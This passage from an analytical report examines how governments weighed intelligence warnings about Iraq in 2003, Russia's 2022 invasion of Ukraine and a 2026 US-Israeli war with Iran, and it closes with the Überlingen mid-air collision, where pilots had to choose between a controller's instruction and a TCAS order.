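
In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis attributes the weapons estimate mostly to plausible inference. Saddam had once had these weapons, had deceived inspectors in the 1990s and was still obstructing them, so the obvious explanation was that he was hiding something. Analysts never seriously tested that assumption. According to the CIA's review, they also relied almost entirely on technical evidence, and tended to see scattered pieces as a coherent programme and then to treat a programme as a finished capability.

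Pillar gives political pressure more weight. He notes that in 2001 the agencies' annual statement on worldwide threats did not mention even the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons, or any stockpiles of chemical or biological ones. Eighteen months later the agencies were confident that the stockpiles existed. Pillar has compared the administration's influence to a strong wind that always blew in one direction, so that analysts could bend with it without noticing. Such indirect pressure is the hardest kind to prove. But the attacks of 11 September came between the two assessments and gave everyone a reason to be more alarmed. Pillar was also a senior official in the agencies that got the weapons wrong, so he has a stake in blaming the leaders.

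Jervis argues that if pressure explained what analysts wrote, their conclusions should have moved towards the administration's wishes on every subject. The administration badly wanted evidence that Saddam was working with terrorists, and the CIA never supplied it. Its head of analysis, Jami Miscik, threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pushing. Nexon thinks this argument fails because an official who expects to lose the dispute over weapons may give way there and resist on terrorism, where the evidence supports them.

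Nexon is right that the terrorism case cannot rule out pressure on analysts' judgments about weapons. But his explanation, that analysts chose when to resist, also has a weakness, because it would fit any mixture of resisting and giving in. The judgments of analysts who had the same information but worked for a government that did not want a war would be better evidence.

Britain cannot provide that comparison. Its official inquiry into the war, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016, and Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, was struck by how similar the two countries were. British and American agencies made very similar errors about weapons. Both also judged correctly that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him, but these judgments did not affect the decision in either country. Because both governments wanted to go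 to war, the matching errors fit either explanation.

France, which opposed the war, is a better test. It was right to doubt the need for war, but it seems to have shared some of the mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons, which supports Jervis. In February 2003 the French foreign minister told the Security Council that France had real suspicions about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. John Keiger, writing in The Spectator, nonetheless credits French intelligence with getting Iraq right and says the French have boasted about it ever since.

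Jervis himself thinks politics played a part in what happened next. In the last month before the invasion, Saddam finally cooperated with the inspectors, who still found no weapons programmes, yet neither American nor British agencies revised their estimates. Jervis concluded from his American research that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers knew the war was coming whatever they said, and "essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work". He conjectures that the same may be true of Britain. On this reading, the agencies made the error through honest inference, and the commitment to war kept them from correcting it. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

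Hindsight also affects how people judge the intelligence agencies. Jervis points out that if Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have cared that the agencies were too certain or too trusting of their sources. One such source told Britain's MI6 about glass spheres filled with poison gas. MI6 found the description credible but noticed that it was remarkably like a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

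The Chilcot report also raises the question of who could have acted on the warnings about postwar Iraq. Tony Blair's inner circle, and to some extent Blair himself, worried about the lack of planning for the occupation, but he never made British support conditional on a decent plan. He believed Britain would have the most influence if it gave Bush full support and argued from the inside, but promising this left him little to bargain with. Jervis calls this a lost opportunity.

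Leaders in both countries had pushed their intelligence agencies to publish reports making the case against Iraq. When the weapons were not found, the public blamed the agencies as well as the politicians.

### What Washington published about Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again that autumn. In early November the CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow to tell the Russians what the Americans could see. Such trips are normally secret, but the White House wanted this one known. A month later officials showed journalists information from an intelligence document showing at least 70,000 Russian troops near the border, as OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) recounts. The US government also released satellite images of the build-up. In January the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, dismissed talk of an invasion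 as "hysteria". On Friday 18 February, Michigan Public (2022) reports, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and that the attack could come within days and might include Kyiv. Russia invaded the following Thursday.

The administration shared more with other governments in private. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *When Diplomacy Goes to War* (2023), Washington had been slow to raise the alarm over Crimea in 2014 and was determined to do better. It gave France and Germany more intelligence than before and briefed the Ukrainians regularly.

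In *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study of these disclosures, Jones (2026) says the administration wanted to counter the pretexts Russia was preparing, to unite NATO, and to reassure the allies closest to Russia. It also hoped to deter Putin, but failed. But disclosure also helps the adversary, which learns from each published report which person or organisation the Americans are watching. It can then improve its security, making the next report harder to get. Jones therefore doubts that disclosure on this scale will become normal.

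The Americans could publish troop numbers, which others could check with commercial satellites, but not how they knew what Putin intended. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, has said that when he visited Washington in November 2021, a senior official told him to start digging trenches. The Ukrainians asked for details and got none.

### Which allies believed it

*Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), from a Dutch research institute, is the fullest study of how allies reacted. It draws on interviews with 44 senior officials at NATO headquarters and in five countries, and sorts NATO members into four groups by how they judged the threat before the invasion and what they did about it.

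| Group | Expected a full-scale invasion | Felt their own survival at risk | Gave Ukraine military support beforehand | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | No, until very late | No | No | Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Türkiye |
| Deer | Yes | Yes | No | Norway, Romania |
| Buzzards | Yes | No | Yes | Canada, Czech Republic, United Kingdom, United States |
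| Wolves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |

The Washington Post's August 2022 reconstruction, summarised in LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), names fewer believers, only Britain and the Baltic states. The difference probably depends on how much belief a country had to show, and how early, to be counted.

The interviews took place after everyone knew the outcome, and officials who had been wrong may have found it easier to blame the Iraq error than their own misjudgment. Sweijs and colleagues attribute the doubt to seven psychological biases, such as assuming that Putin would reason as a Western leader would. They looked for these biases mainly in people who turned out to be wrong, so their study is better evidence of what officials thought than of why.

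### Why Paris and Berlin doubted

The chapter on France by Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025), *Diplomacy at All Costs*, has the most detail. A senior French officer told them that colleagues suspected the Americans of "telling us lies" about their more precise intelligence to push France into something aggressive, a suspicion that went back to Iraq.

A serious error by a source is a good reason to trust it somewhat less, so the historian Beatrice Heuser is too harsh when, in her preface to the main report, she calls such distrust a "repetition fallacy" because Iraq's weapons had nothing to do with Russia's army. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a French analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 10% and thinks the Americans would warn of a real one 90% of the time. If the analyst thinks they would also give a warning 5% of the time when no invasion is coming, a warning raises the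 probability to 67%. If, because of Iraq, the analyst puts that false-warning rate at 30%, the same warning raises the probability only to 25%.

But French officials could check the most visible evidence without trusting the Americans. French military intelligence had seen the same deployments, and a foreign ministry official recalled seeing "exactly the same thing" as Washington. The two governments disagreed about what the deployments meant. Many in Paris thought Russia was putting pressure on Ukraine over the Minsk agreements, the unfinished peace deal for eastern Ukraine that France and Germany had helped negotiate. In their view, Putin already got much of what he wanted through subversion and economic pressure, and a full-scale war looked ruinous for Russia. The French defence ministry ran several wargames with outside experts, who all thought a full-scale invasion very unlikely.

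French intelligence at first judged that the Russian troops were not ready for intense fighting. In January 2022 the Americans and British shared new evidence of Russian capabilities, and French analysts came to think that Russia could control all of Ukraine within a few days. They still did not expect Russia to invade, because they thought it would lose too much. They could fit almost any evidence about the Russian army to that belief, as Israel's analysts had done with their conception in 1973.

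Other sources seemed to confirm French doubts that Russia would launch a large invasion. French diplomats trusted what their Russian counterparts told them, and one French officer thinks that some of those Russians sincerely believed there would be no such invasion. Ukraine's government said it did not expect one either. In late summer 2021, the Americans had seemed relaxed about a long essay by Putin on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians, and their reaction reassured some officials in Paris. Biden also confused the French by warning of an invasion while ruling out sending American troops, which one French diplomat called an "inappropriate mix of options".

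German intelligence was slow to accept the warnings of an invasion. The BND, the foreign intelligence service, told a parliamentary committee on 16 February that Russia was ready to attack at any time but that the order had not yet been given. Its chief, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by car. Researchers at German universities and think tanks had done better, giving accurate warnings in public since November. According to CSDS (2023), a research centre in Brussels, France and Germany "did not follow through on the information they had at hand".

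Acting on the warning would also have been expensive. Keiger attributes German and Italian doubt to their dependence on Russian oil and gas, and French doubt to the size of French business in Russia. Sweijs and colleagues found that trade mattered relatively little in the French case, although one officer told them there were so many economic links that war with Russia seemed "totally insane". The energy explanation is stronger for Germany, because a government that expected war would have had to find other gas in the middle of winter.

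### What alarm would have cost Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky had a more direct reason to play the warnings down. Warning the public of an invasion scares off investors and drives families and businesses abroad, even if the attack never comes. He said in August 2022 that openly repeating the American warnings would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month from the previous October, and that Russia would then have taken the weakened country in three days.

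Over the four months before the invasion, that comes to $28 billion. If an early public alarm would have averted $100 billion of damage (an invented figure), the cost-loss rule would justify the alarm only when the chance of an invasion was above 28%. Ukrainian military experts argued in late January that Russia had too few troops to take most of the country, so a lower estimate was not absurd then. It is also unclear how much an early public alarm would have helped.

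The calculation applies to public alarm, though, and quieter preparation was much less disruptive. Ukraine moved some aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack, which helped them survive the first strikes. It could have done more of this sooner without causing a run on the banks. Zelensky's public calm also misled people who took it as evidence that an invasion was unlikely. French officials treated Ukrainian disbelief as a second opinion, but Zelensky had good reason to sound confident and would probably have done so even if he had expected an invasion.

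### Who acted

Britain began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January 2022. The United States, Canada, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Baltic states also gave military support. The US government prepared sanctions with its allies and secretly pulled some of its intelligence personnel out of Ukraine.

Some companies acted too. The head of one company's intelligence team, a former American intelligence officer, writes in The Cipher Brief that the team predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours and that managers moved staff before the invasion. This is the team leader's own account, though the Wall Street Journal put the team's work on its front page in December 2022. Companies that moved staff for invasions that never happened do not get such coverage.

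The company's decision was easier than any government's. Moving employees for a few weeks costs little compared with losing them. Managers needed nobody else's consent, and Putin would not treat a few transferred staff as a provocation. A French minister who wanted to send weapons had to consider the cost, the consent of others and Putin's reaction, and French diplomats feared that even a small delivery would give Putin a reason to invade.

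The former officer argues that governments fail to act on correct warnings because it is usually easier to see who is responsible for a false alarm than for a missed warning. This account of incentives is persuasive, but the article's criticism of governments for imposing sanctions only after the invasion is less convincing. Western leaders were threatening sanctions to stop Putin from invading, and imposing them early would have removed the threat. Weapons are a better example, because Ukraine could use them only if they arrived in time.

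### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The agencies that predicted the invasion badly misjudged what would follow. American intelligence reports predicted that Kyiv would fall within a week or two, according to The Intercept (2022), and the CIA was already planning to support a Ukrainian insurgency after a Russian victory. One former senior official said the agency "got it completely wrong". CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes outside experts' judgments of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality", and finds their certainty as remarkable as their error.

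This second error, the American prediction that Ukraine would collapse, weakened the response to the correct American warning that Russia would attack. Anyone who believed both had a reason to think weapons would be useless. A French officer explained that because Paris expected the Russians to take control easily, "we didn't think about helping them by providing […] weapons".

It makes little sense to call an agency, or even a single warning, simply accurate. In 2022 the Americans were right about Russia's preparations and Putin's intention, but wrong about how well each side would fight. In 2002 and 2003 they were wrong about Saddam's weapons, though they correctly predicted the violence that would follow his overthrow.

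### How much reputation mattered

The two Iraq documents came from the same agencies within about three months of each other, so readers had much the same reasons to trust both. The administration publicised the estimate that helped its case and did little with the assessments that complicated it. That difference can be explained by the documents' content but not by the agencies' reputation. Timing may also have contributed, since Bush was more deeply committed to the war by January, and Jervis's theory predicts that estimates count for less after a leader has committed to a policy. The effects of content and timing cannot be separated in this case.

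The NATO allies in 2022 offer a different comparison, because they all heard roughly the same warning from a source with the same record. If the error over Iraq had determined who believed the warning, the countries most embarrassed by the false intelligence should have been the most sceptical. Poland, which sent soldiers to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, believed the warning about Ukraine, and so did Canada, which stayed out of Iraq. Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, which had supported Bush politically in 2003, were among the doubters. Distance from Russia and access to the underlying intelligence both fit this pattern better than countries' positions on Iraq do. Canada had that access as a member of the Five Eyes network of English-speaking countries.

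The error over Iraq probably did the most harm to the credibility of the claim about Putin's intention, which allies had no means of checking. It also gave governments that already had reasons to doubt the warning a respectable way to say so. Better proof of intention might have persuaded some of them, but the Americans could not provide it without exposing their sources.

The doubters could still have prepared more than they did. In the invented example, the analyst who distrusts the Americans because of Iraq puts the chance of invasion at 25%, which is high enough to justify many precautions. Germany could have filled its gas storage and kept its intelligence chief at home. France was right to keep negotiating at those odds, but it could have planned for a war at the same time.

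## Iran in 2026: warnings delivered before a war and not followed

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government and said the war would end within six weeks, but it had not ended by December. By several accounts, senior officials had warned Trump in person, whereas the assessments of postwar Iraq in 2003 went to scores of officials who may never have read them.

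### What officials reportedly told Trump

Officials reportedly warned that killing Khamenei could bring harder-line leaders to power. They also said Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20% of the world's oil, and could strike American forces and partners. Almost everything the public knows about these conversations comes from anonymous sources. Officials who speak after a war goes badly have a reason to say they saw it coming, so the earliest accounts are the most valuable.

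Banco's Reuters report, *Prior to Iran attacks, CIA assessed Khamenei would be replaced by IRCG* (2026), appeared on the day of the attack, before anyone knew who would succeed Khamenei. It described CIA assessments from the previous two weeks. Two sources said the agency thought hardliners from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects clerical rule, would likely take over. In another version of the story, Banco wrote "could" instead of "would likely" and cited a third source who called this one of several scenarios. A summary in The Jerusalem Post adds "equally hard-line clerics" to the possible successors and says the CIA presented its assessments to the White House.

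The National Intelligence Council was also pessimistic. In February it judged that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the attackers killed the current leaders. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, attribute this to two people familiar with the report. Tulsi Gabbard had dismissed the council's acting chair the year before.

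General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also warned Trump in several briefings that an attack could lead Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz with mines, drones and missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima in mid-March. *Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say* (Landay, Stewart and Banco, 2026) reports that the agencies thought Iran was likely to attack American military and diplomatic posts and said it "could" also hit allies. One source said an attack on allies was not "a guarantee, but it certainly was on the list of potential outcomes".

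In August The Wall Street Journal reported that Gabbard, while Director of National Intelligence, had warned Trump in the Oval Office days before the war of a harder-line successor to Khamenei, a closure of the strait, and attacks on American forces and allies. By the time the report appeared, she had left the post and the war was unpopular, so it is weaker evidence of her exact words. Summaries of the report also differ. Ynet has her saying that Khamenei's death "could" produce a harder-line government, while Political Wire's *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026) quotes the Journal's wording as "would likely usher in".

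| Warning | Reported strength | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harder-line leaders would follow Khamenei | "Could" or "likely", depending on the account | On 8 March senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba; the Revolutionary Guard still controlled the country in August |
| Bombing would not bring a new government | Likely | The system survived |
| Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz | "Could" from Caine, "likely" in other accounts | Iran stopped almost all shipping within about two weeks |
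| Iran would strike American forces and diplomatic posts | Likely | By August, combat-related operations had killed 18 American service members, and 756 more had wounds |
| Iran would strike American partners | "Could" | Iran hit Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait |

All these warnings were broadly right. According to ABC News, Gabbard confirmed to the House that American agencies consider Mojtaba Khamenei more hardline than his father. It is harder to tell whether he is also more willing to build nuclear weapons, as she reportedly warned.

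The dispute over the Strait of Hormuz lasted much longer than Trump expected. An interim agreement in June was supposed to reopen the strait, but Iran soon resumed its attacks on ships. Nuclear talks ended in August without a deal, and Trump turned to sanctions and a blockade. On 3 December, Iran claimed that another tanker had hit a mine, while the US military said its blockade had turned back 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

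### The Senate hearing of 18 March

On 16 March Trump said twice that Iran's strikes on the Gulf states had come as a surprise. "Nobody expected that. We were shocked," he said. Two days later the heads of the intelligence agencies appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee for their annual public hearing.

Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she had told Trump that Iran would probably strike its neighbours and close the strait. "I have not and won't divulge internal conversations," she replied, according to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026). She also said she was not aware of Trump's claims to have been surprised. Another Democrat, Ron Wyden, said the agencies had testified a year earlier that Iran could carry out regional strikes and disrupt energy shipments through Hormuz.

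Senator Angus King, an independent, got slightly further. *Intelligence Officials Tell Senator King They Assessed Iran Would Likely Hold* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2026) records that Gabbard confirmed a long-standing assessment that Iran would probably use the strait as leverage. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran had "specific plans" to hit energy sites across the region, and that the defence and state departments had taken protective measures in response. Neither said whether anyone had told the president.

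The testimony at the hearing established what the agencies believed and that they briefed the administration regularly. It did not establish that Trump had known Iran would target the strait, although The Washington Times (2026) concluded from the hearing that he had. Senator Mark Kelly complained that he still could not find out whether Trump knew or "just disregard[ed] it".

Such conversations can reasonably be kept private, because a president who expects to read his advisers' words in a newspaper may stop asking for advice. But the refusal also spared Gabbard from contradicting Trump in public. Warner noticed that she had skipped a passage of her written testimony saying that American strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capacity. Gabbard said she was short of time. The passage would have weakened the administration's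 claim that Iran was an imminent threat.

Joe Kent, who had pushed to have the Venezuelan assessment rewritten, resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center the day before the hearing because he did not believe that claim. Ratcliffe told the senators that Kent was wrong.

### The damage assessment of 2025

Another witness, Lieutenant General James Adams, led the Defense Intelligence Agency because the administration had removed his predecessor, Jeffrey Kruse. After the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear facilities in June 2025, Trump announced that they had been obliterated. A leaked preliminary assessment from Kruse's agency suggested that the attack had set the nuclear programme back by only months, though the analysts had limited confidence in the assessment.

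*Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says Kruse lost his job "apparently more for the contradiction than the leak itself". Warner told the hearing much the same. The motive for the removal is less certain than the removal itself, because RUSI's wording is cautious and Warner is a political opponent of the president.

It is also hard to say whether the assessment was right. In March 2026 Gabbard said aloud that Iran had been trying to recover from "severe damage" to its nuclear sites, but wrote in her testimony that it was not rebuilding its enrichment capacity. If Iran was not trying to recover, the time it took would show little about how quickly it could have recovered.

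By February 2026, American analysts had seen senior officials lose their jobs after contradicting Trump on Venezuela and Iran. The CIA and the National Intelligence Council still wrote estimates that he would not have liked. This is some evidence that the dismissals had not silenced analysts, although it doesn't show how many estimates were softened or never written.

### Ignored, accepted or mistaken

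Critics of Trump say he had sound analysis and acted against it. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the agencies did their job, but Trump preferred people who made an attack sound easy. Citing earlier news reports, it says Ratcliffe called the idea of toppling the regime "farcical" and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with a single profane word.

Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored* argues more narrowly that an estimate that the regime would survive did not rule out a war to damage Iran's missiles or navy, but should have made the administration choose that aim and drop regime change. The administration never clearly did. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the war was not about changing the regime, while Trump said he wanted a new one.

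The administration says it knew the risks and accepted them. "We planned for it. We recognize it," Hegseth said of the closure of the strait. Before Trump approved the attack, he and his advisers discussed how to force the strait open and escort tankers through it. John Bolton, who discussed the danger with Trump as a national security adviser in his first term, considers it "impossible to believe" that the closure surprised Trump.

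Rubio also argued that Israel had already decided to strike, and that Trump joined in rather than wait for Iran to retaliate against American troops (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that is true, staying out would not have made those troops safe, and the only downside of joining was the additional danger. But Trump could have tried to restrain Israel, so he did not have to treat an Israeli attack as inevitable.

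Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, puts more of the blame on the agencies. In Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War*, he argues that they undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000 and overestimated how many of them American strikes had destroyed. Iran fired two missiles towards the island of Diego Garcia, which suggests to him that estimates of their range were wrong by as much as 50%. He also says the agencies did not predict attacks on industrial sites in Qatar and Oman, which have friendly relations with Iran.

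Rubin's article is an opinion piece from April 2026, and some of his criticisms are doubtful. Part of his complaint about missile range concerns the Congressional Research Service, which is not an intelligence agency. Ratcliffe's testimony about Iran's plans to hit energy sites also suggests that the agencies foresaw some of the attacks on industry, even if they did not foresee which countries Iran would hit. But if the missile count was too low, Trump's advisers would have underestimated how long Iran could keep firing, which would have made the risk easier to accept. The missile count has no bearing on the warnings about Khamenei's successors, which were right.

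American planners also misjudged how Iran would close the strait. Most analysts expected Iran to lay mines, according to *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Mines would also stop Iran's own tankers, so Rubio could argue in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide". Expecting mines therefore made a closure seem less likely. In the first weeks of the war, Iran relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones, which let it attack other countries' ships while its own oil went through. Caine had reportedly mentioned drones and missiles as well as mines, so at least one of Trump's advisers had described the danger more accurately than the planners had.

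### How to tell disbelief from an accepted risk

A president can truthfully say he knew about a risk and accepted it, even if the risk he had in mind was much smaller than the one his analysts described. According to the Wall Street Journal, Trump acknowledged that Iran might close the strait but said Tehran would probably give in first, and that the military could handle a closure if it came. Those beliefs would make a closure seem both less likely and less harmful.

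Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts put the chance of the strait closing at 70%, expect the closure to last six months and estimate the damage at $100 billion a month. The expected loss is 0.7 × 6 × $100 billion, or $420 billion. If the president puts the chance at 20% and expects the navy to reopen the strait in a month, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1 × $100 billion, or $20 billion. The risk he thinks he is accepting is about a twentieth as large as the one the analysts warned of.

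Preparations are better evidence of what a leader believed than later statements, because someone who expects retaliation has reason to prepare defences in advance. RUSI argues that an administration expecting heavy retaliation would probably have moved more missile defences to the Gulf. It might also have attacked the Revolutionary Guard's small boats before Iran's conventional warships.

The State Department did not order staff out of several embassies until the bombing had begun. By then commercial airspace had closed, leaving tens of thousands of Americans stranded. The delay may reflect a need for secrecy rather than disbelief in the warnings, since the operation depended on surprise and evacuating embassies would have alerted Iran. The choice of targets is better evidence of whether officials believed the warnings, because planners could have changed the targets without Iran noticing.

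The United States did make some preparations. The White House says American forces destroyed many mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels, which supports its claim that it expected Iran to act in the strait. A military report obtained by CBS News concludes that commanders made every effort to protect their soldiers before the war's deadliest strike on American soldiers, in Kuwait. Some survivors and bereaved families have criticised the Pentagon's handling of the attack.

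The evidence points to a different answer for each warning. On Hormuz, Trump seems to have believed that a closure was possible, but less likely and less serious than he was warned. On the Gulf states, the Journal's sources say he and some advisers were surprised by how widely Iran retaliated, which matches what he said in public. On the regime, he urged Iranians to rise up although his intelligence council thought a new government unlikely. The simplest explanation is that he didn't believe the council, but he may have believed it and still thought the attempt worth making.

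Written records from before the war would settle more of this. Just Security proposes that Congress always receive a record of what the agencies assessed before the use of force, including their confidence, dissents and the assumptions behind the plan. Dated orders would also help. If they showed, for example, that Trump approved an escort plan but nobody assigned ships to it until March, the planning that Hegseth described would count for less.

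### Venezuela, Israel and the appeal of a quick victory

In January 2026 American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing a soldier. The raid increased Trump's trust in Caine, and both RUSI and The New York Times think it raised his hopes for Iran. It was good evidence that the American military could find and seize a leader, but weak evidence about whether Iran's government would fall. Even in Venezuela the rest of the leadership stayed in place and began cooperating with Washington. The intelligence council had found no united opposition in Iran ready to take over. Trump still makes the comparison, writing in December that the United States "won the war in Venezuela in one day".

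Iran's past behaviour was also reassuring. It had threatened to close the strait in late 2011 but backed down after President Obama sent a secret warning to Khamenei, and it left the strait open after the bombing of June 2025. Dennis Ross, an Obama adviser, concluded from the 2011 episode that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait. In 2026 the attack threatened their survival, so they had much less to lose. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, thinks this is why they closed the strait. Iran had also hinted at the closure publicly in mid-February, when the Revolutionary Guard held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

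Israel offered Trump a more attractive forecast than his own agencies did. Prime Minister Netanyahu came to Washington in early February and argued that a quick attack could shatter Iran's forces, leave the regime too weak to retaliate for long and perhaps bring it down. Israel wanted the war, so his forecast needed careful checking. But Israel's agencies had excellent sources inside Iran and had earned trust by finding people and weapons, and Trump may have extended that trust to Netanyahu's political prediction.

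Other advisers urged caution. Vice President JD Vance argued that Iran might still give up its nuclear programme through talks, and that if they failed, Trump would have a stronger case for an attack. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, the Pentagon's "decisive" options persuaded Trump instead. Hegseth and Caine repeatedly told him that they could manage any complications. Caine had therefore both warned Trump and given him a reason to worry less about the warning. Trump relied on the reassurance, as Jervis would expect of a leader already inclined to act.

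Few people were in a position to object. The White House had halved the National Security Council's staff to around 150 in May 2025, and only a small group planned the war. Officials say this allowed quick decisions and prevented leaks. It also meant that some senior diplomats responsible for the Middle East first heard of the bombing from the news. In *How the National Security Council typically functions*, Treverton (2026), a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, regrets the loss of a process in which deputies from each department argue over the options first. He concluded in March that Gabbard had no part in the decision, but the later report of her Oval Office meeting suggests that she was consulted and lost the argument.

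Trump said in a radio interview on 13 March that he let advisers speak their minds, but that their differences never amounted to much: "I convince them all to, let's do it my way."

### Intelligence for finding targets

Trump discounted the agencies' view of what would follow an attack but relied on them heavily to carry it out. The CIA had reportedly located Khamenei with "high fidelity" and shared the intelligence with Israel, and that intelligence determined when the attack began. The opening strikes killed an estimated 40 Iranian officials. At the March hearing, Ratcliffe and the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, praised the agencies mainly for stealing secrets and supporting operations.

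Some of the targeting intelligence was also seriously wrong. A missile hit an Iranian girls' school and killed more than 165 people, most of them children. A preliminary American investigation found that US forces had probably fired the missile. *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump that Iran could block* (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026) cites reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated data.

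Responsible Statecraft explains the contrast by saying that governments welcome intelligence when it permits action and set it aside when it gets in the way. A more innocent explanation is that a sensible leader might rely more on a report of where a man is sleeping than on an estimate of who will govern Iran in a year, even if only because the report is more usable and easier to check. The report is specific, and a commander can act on it at once and soon find out whether it was right. The estimate is uncertain, and nobody can check it before the decision.

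But Netanyahu's forecast that the regime would be weakened and might collapse was at least as uncertain as the council's estimate, and Trump could not check it either. If uncertainty had been his main objection to strategic estimates, he should have doubted both.

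## Collision alerts and famine forecasts: deciding the response in advance

In the cases so far, leaders decided what to do about a warning after it arrived, often when they already had a policy to defend. The alternative is to decide in advance, as airlines do with collision alerts and aid agencies have begun to do with forecasts of floods and droughts.

### How two aircraft get opposite orders

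Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works without help from the ground. It sends out radio signals, and equipment on nearby aircraft replies. TCAS uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction, height and speed of approach, and every second it recalculates the time until that aircraft will be closest.

If two aircraft look likely to pass too close, their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, first warns the pilots with "traffic, traffic". Above 20,000 feet, this warning comes about 48 seconds before the closest point. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. These figures come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators, on a 2002 collision.

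When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should react within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, TCAS raises the rate to 2,500. A pilot who does the opposite is therefore flying towards the height TCAS is sending the other aircraft to.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens and guiding a delayed airliner to another airport. Because of maintenance, his radar no longer displayed collision warnings and his direct telephone lines were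 down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces nearby traffic | TCAS announces nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain follows it |
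| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out too | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

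All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew may have hesitated. Six seconds after the order to climb, the pilot pulled back on the controls and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot soon pushed the controls forward again.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction could have worked on its own. By the time of the collision the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height, so it would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Following TCAS would also have worked. In a statement published with BFU (2004), Switzerland cited a simulation in which both crews obeyed TCAS and passed each other safely.

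The Tupolev's crew had some excuse. Their manual described the controller's instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, though it also told pilots to follow its orders. Russia said a climb looked dangerous because the controller had just told the crew about traffic at 36,000 feet, which was by then above them. He had also told them to look to the right when the Boeing was on their left. The German investigators counted the crew's descent among the immediate causes, but also blamed the controller's late instruction and rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory.

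### The machine's order takes priority

In a similar incident in January 2001, two large airliners had nearly collided over Japan, and passengers and crew were hurt. There too, a controller had contradicted TCAS and pilots had flown against its instruction. The investigators' report on that incident is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

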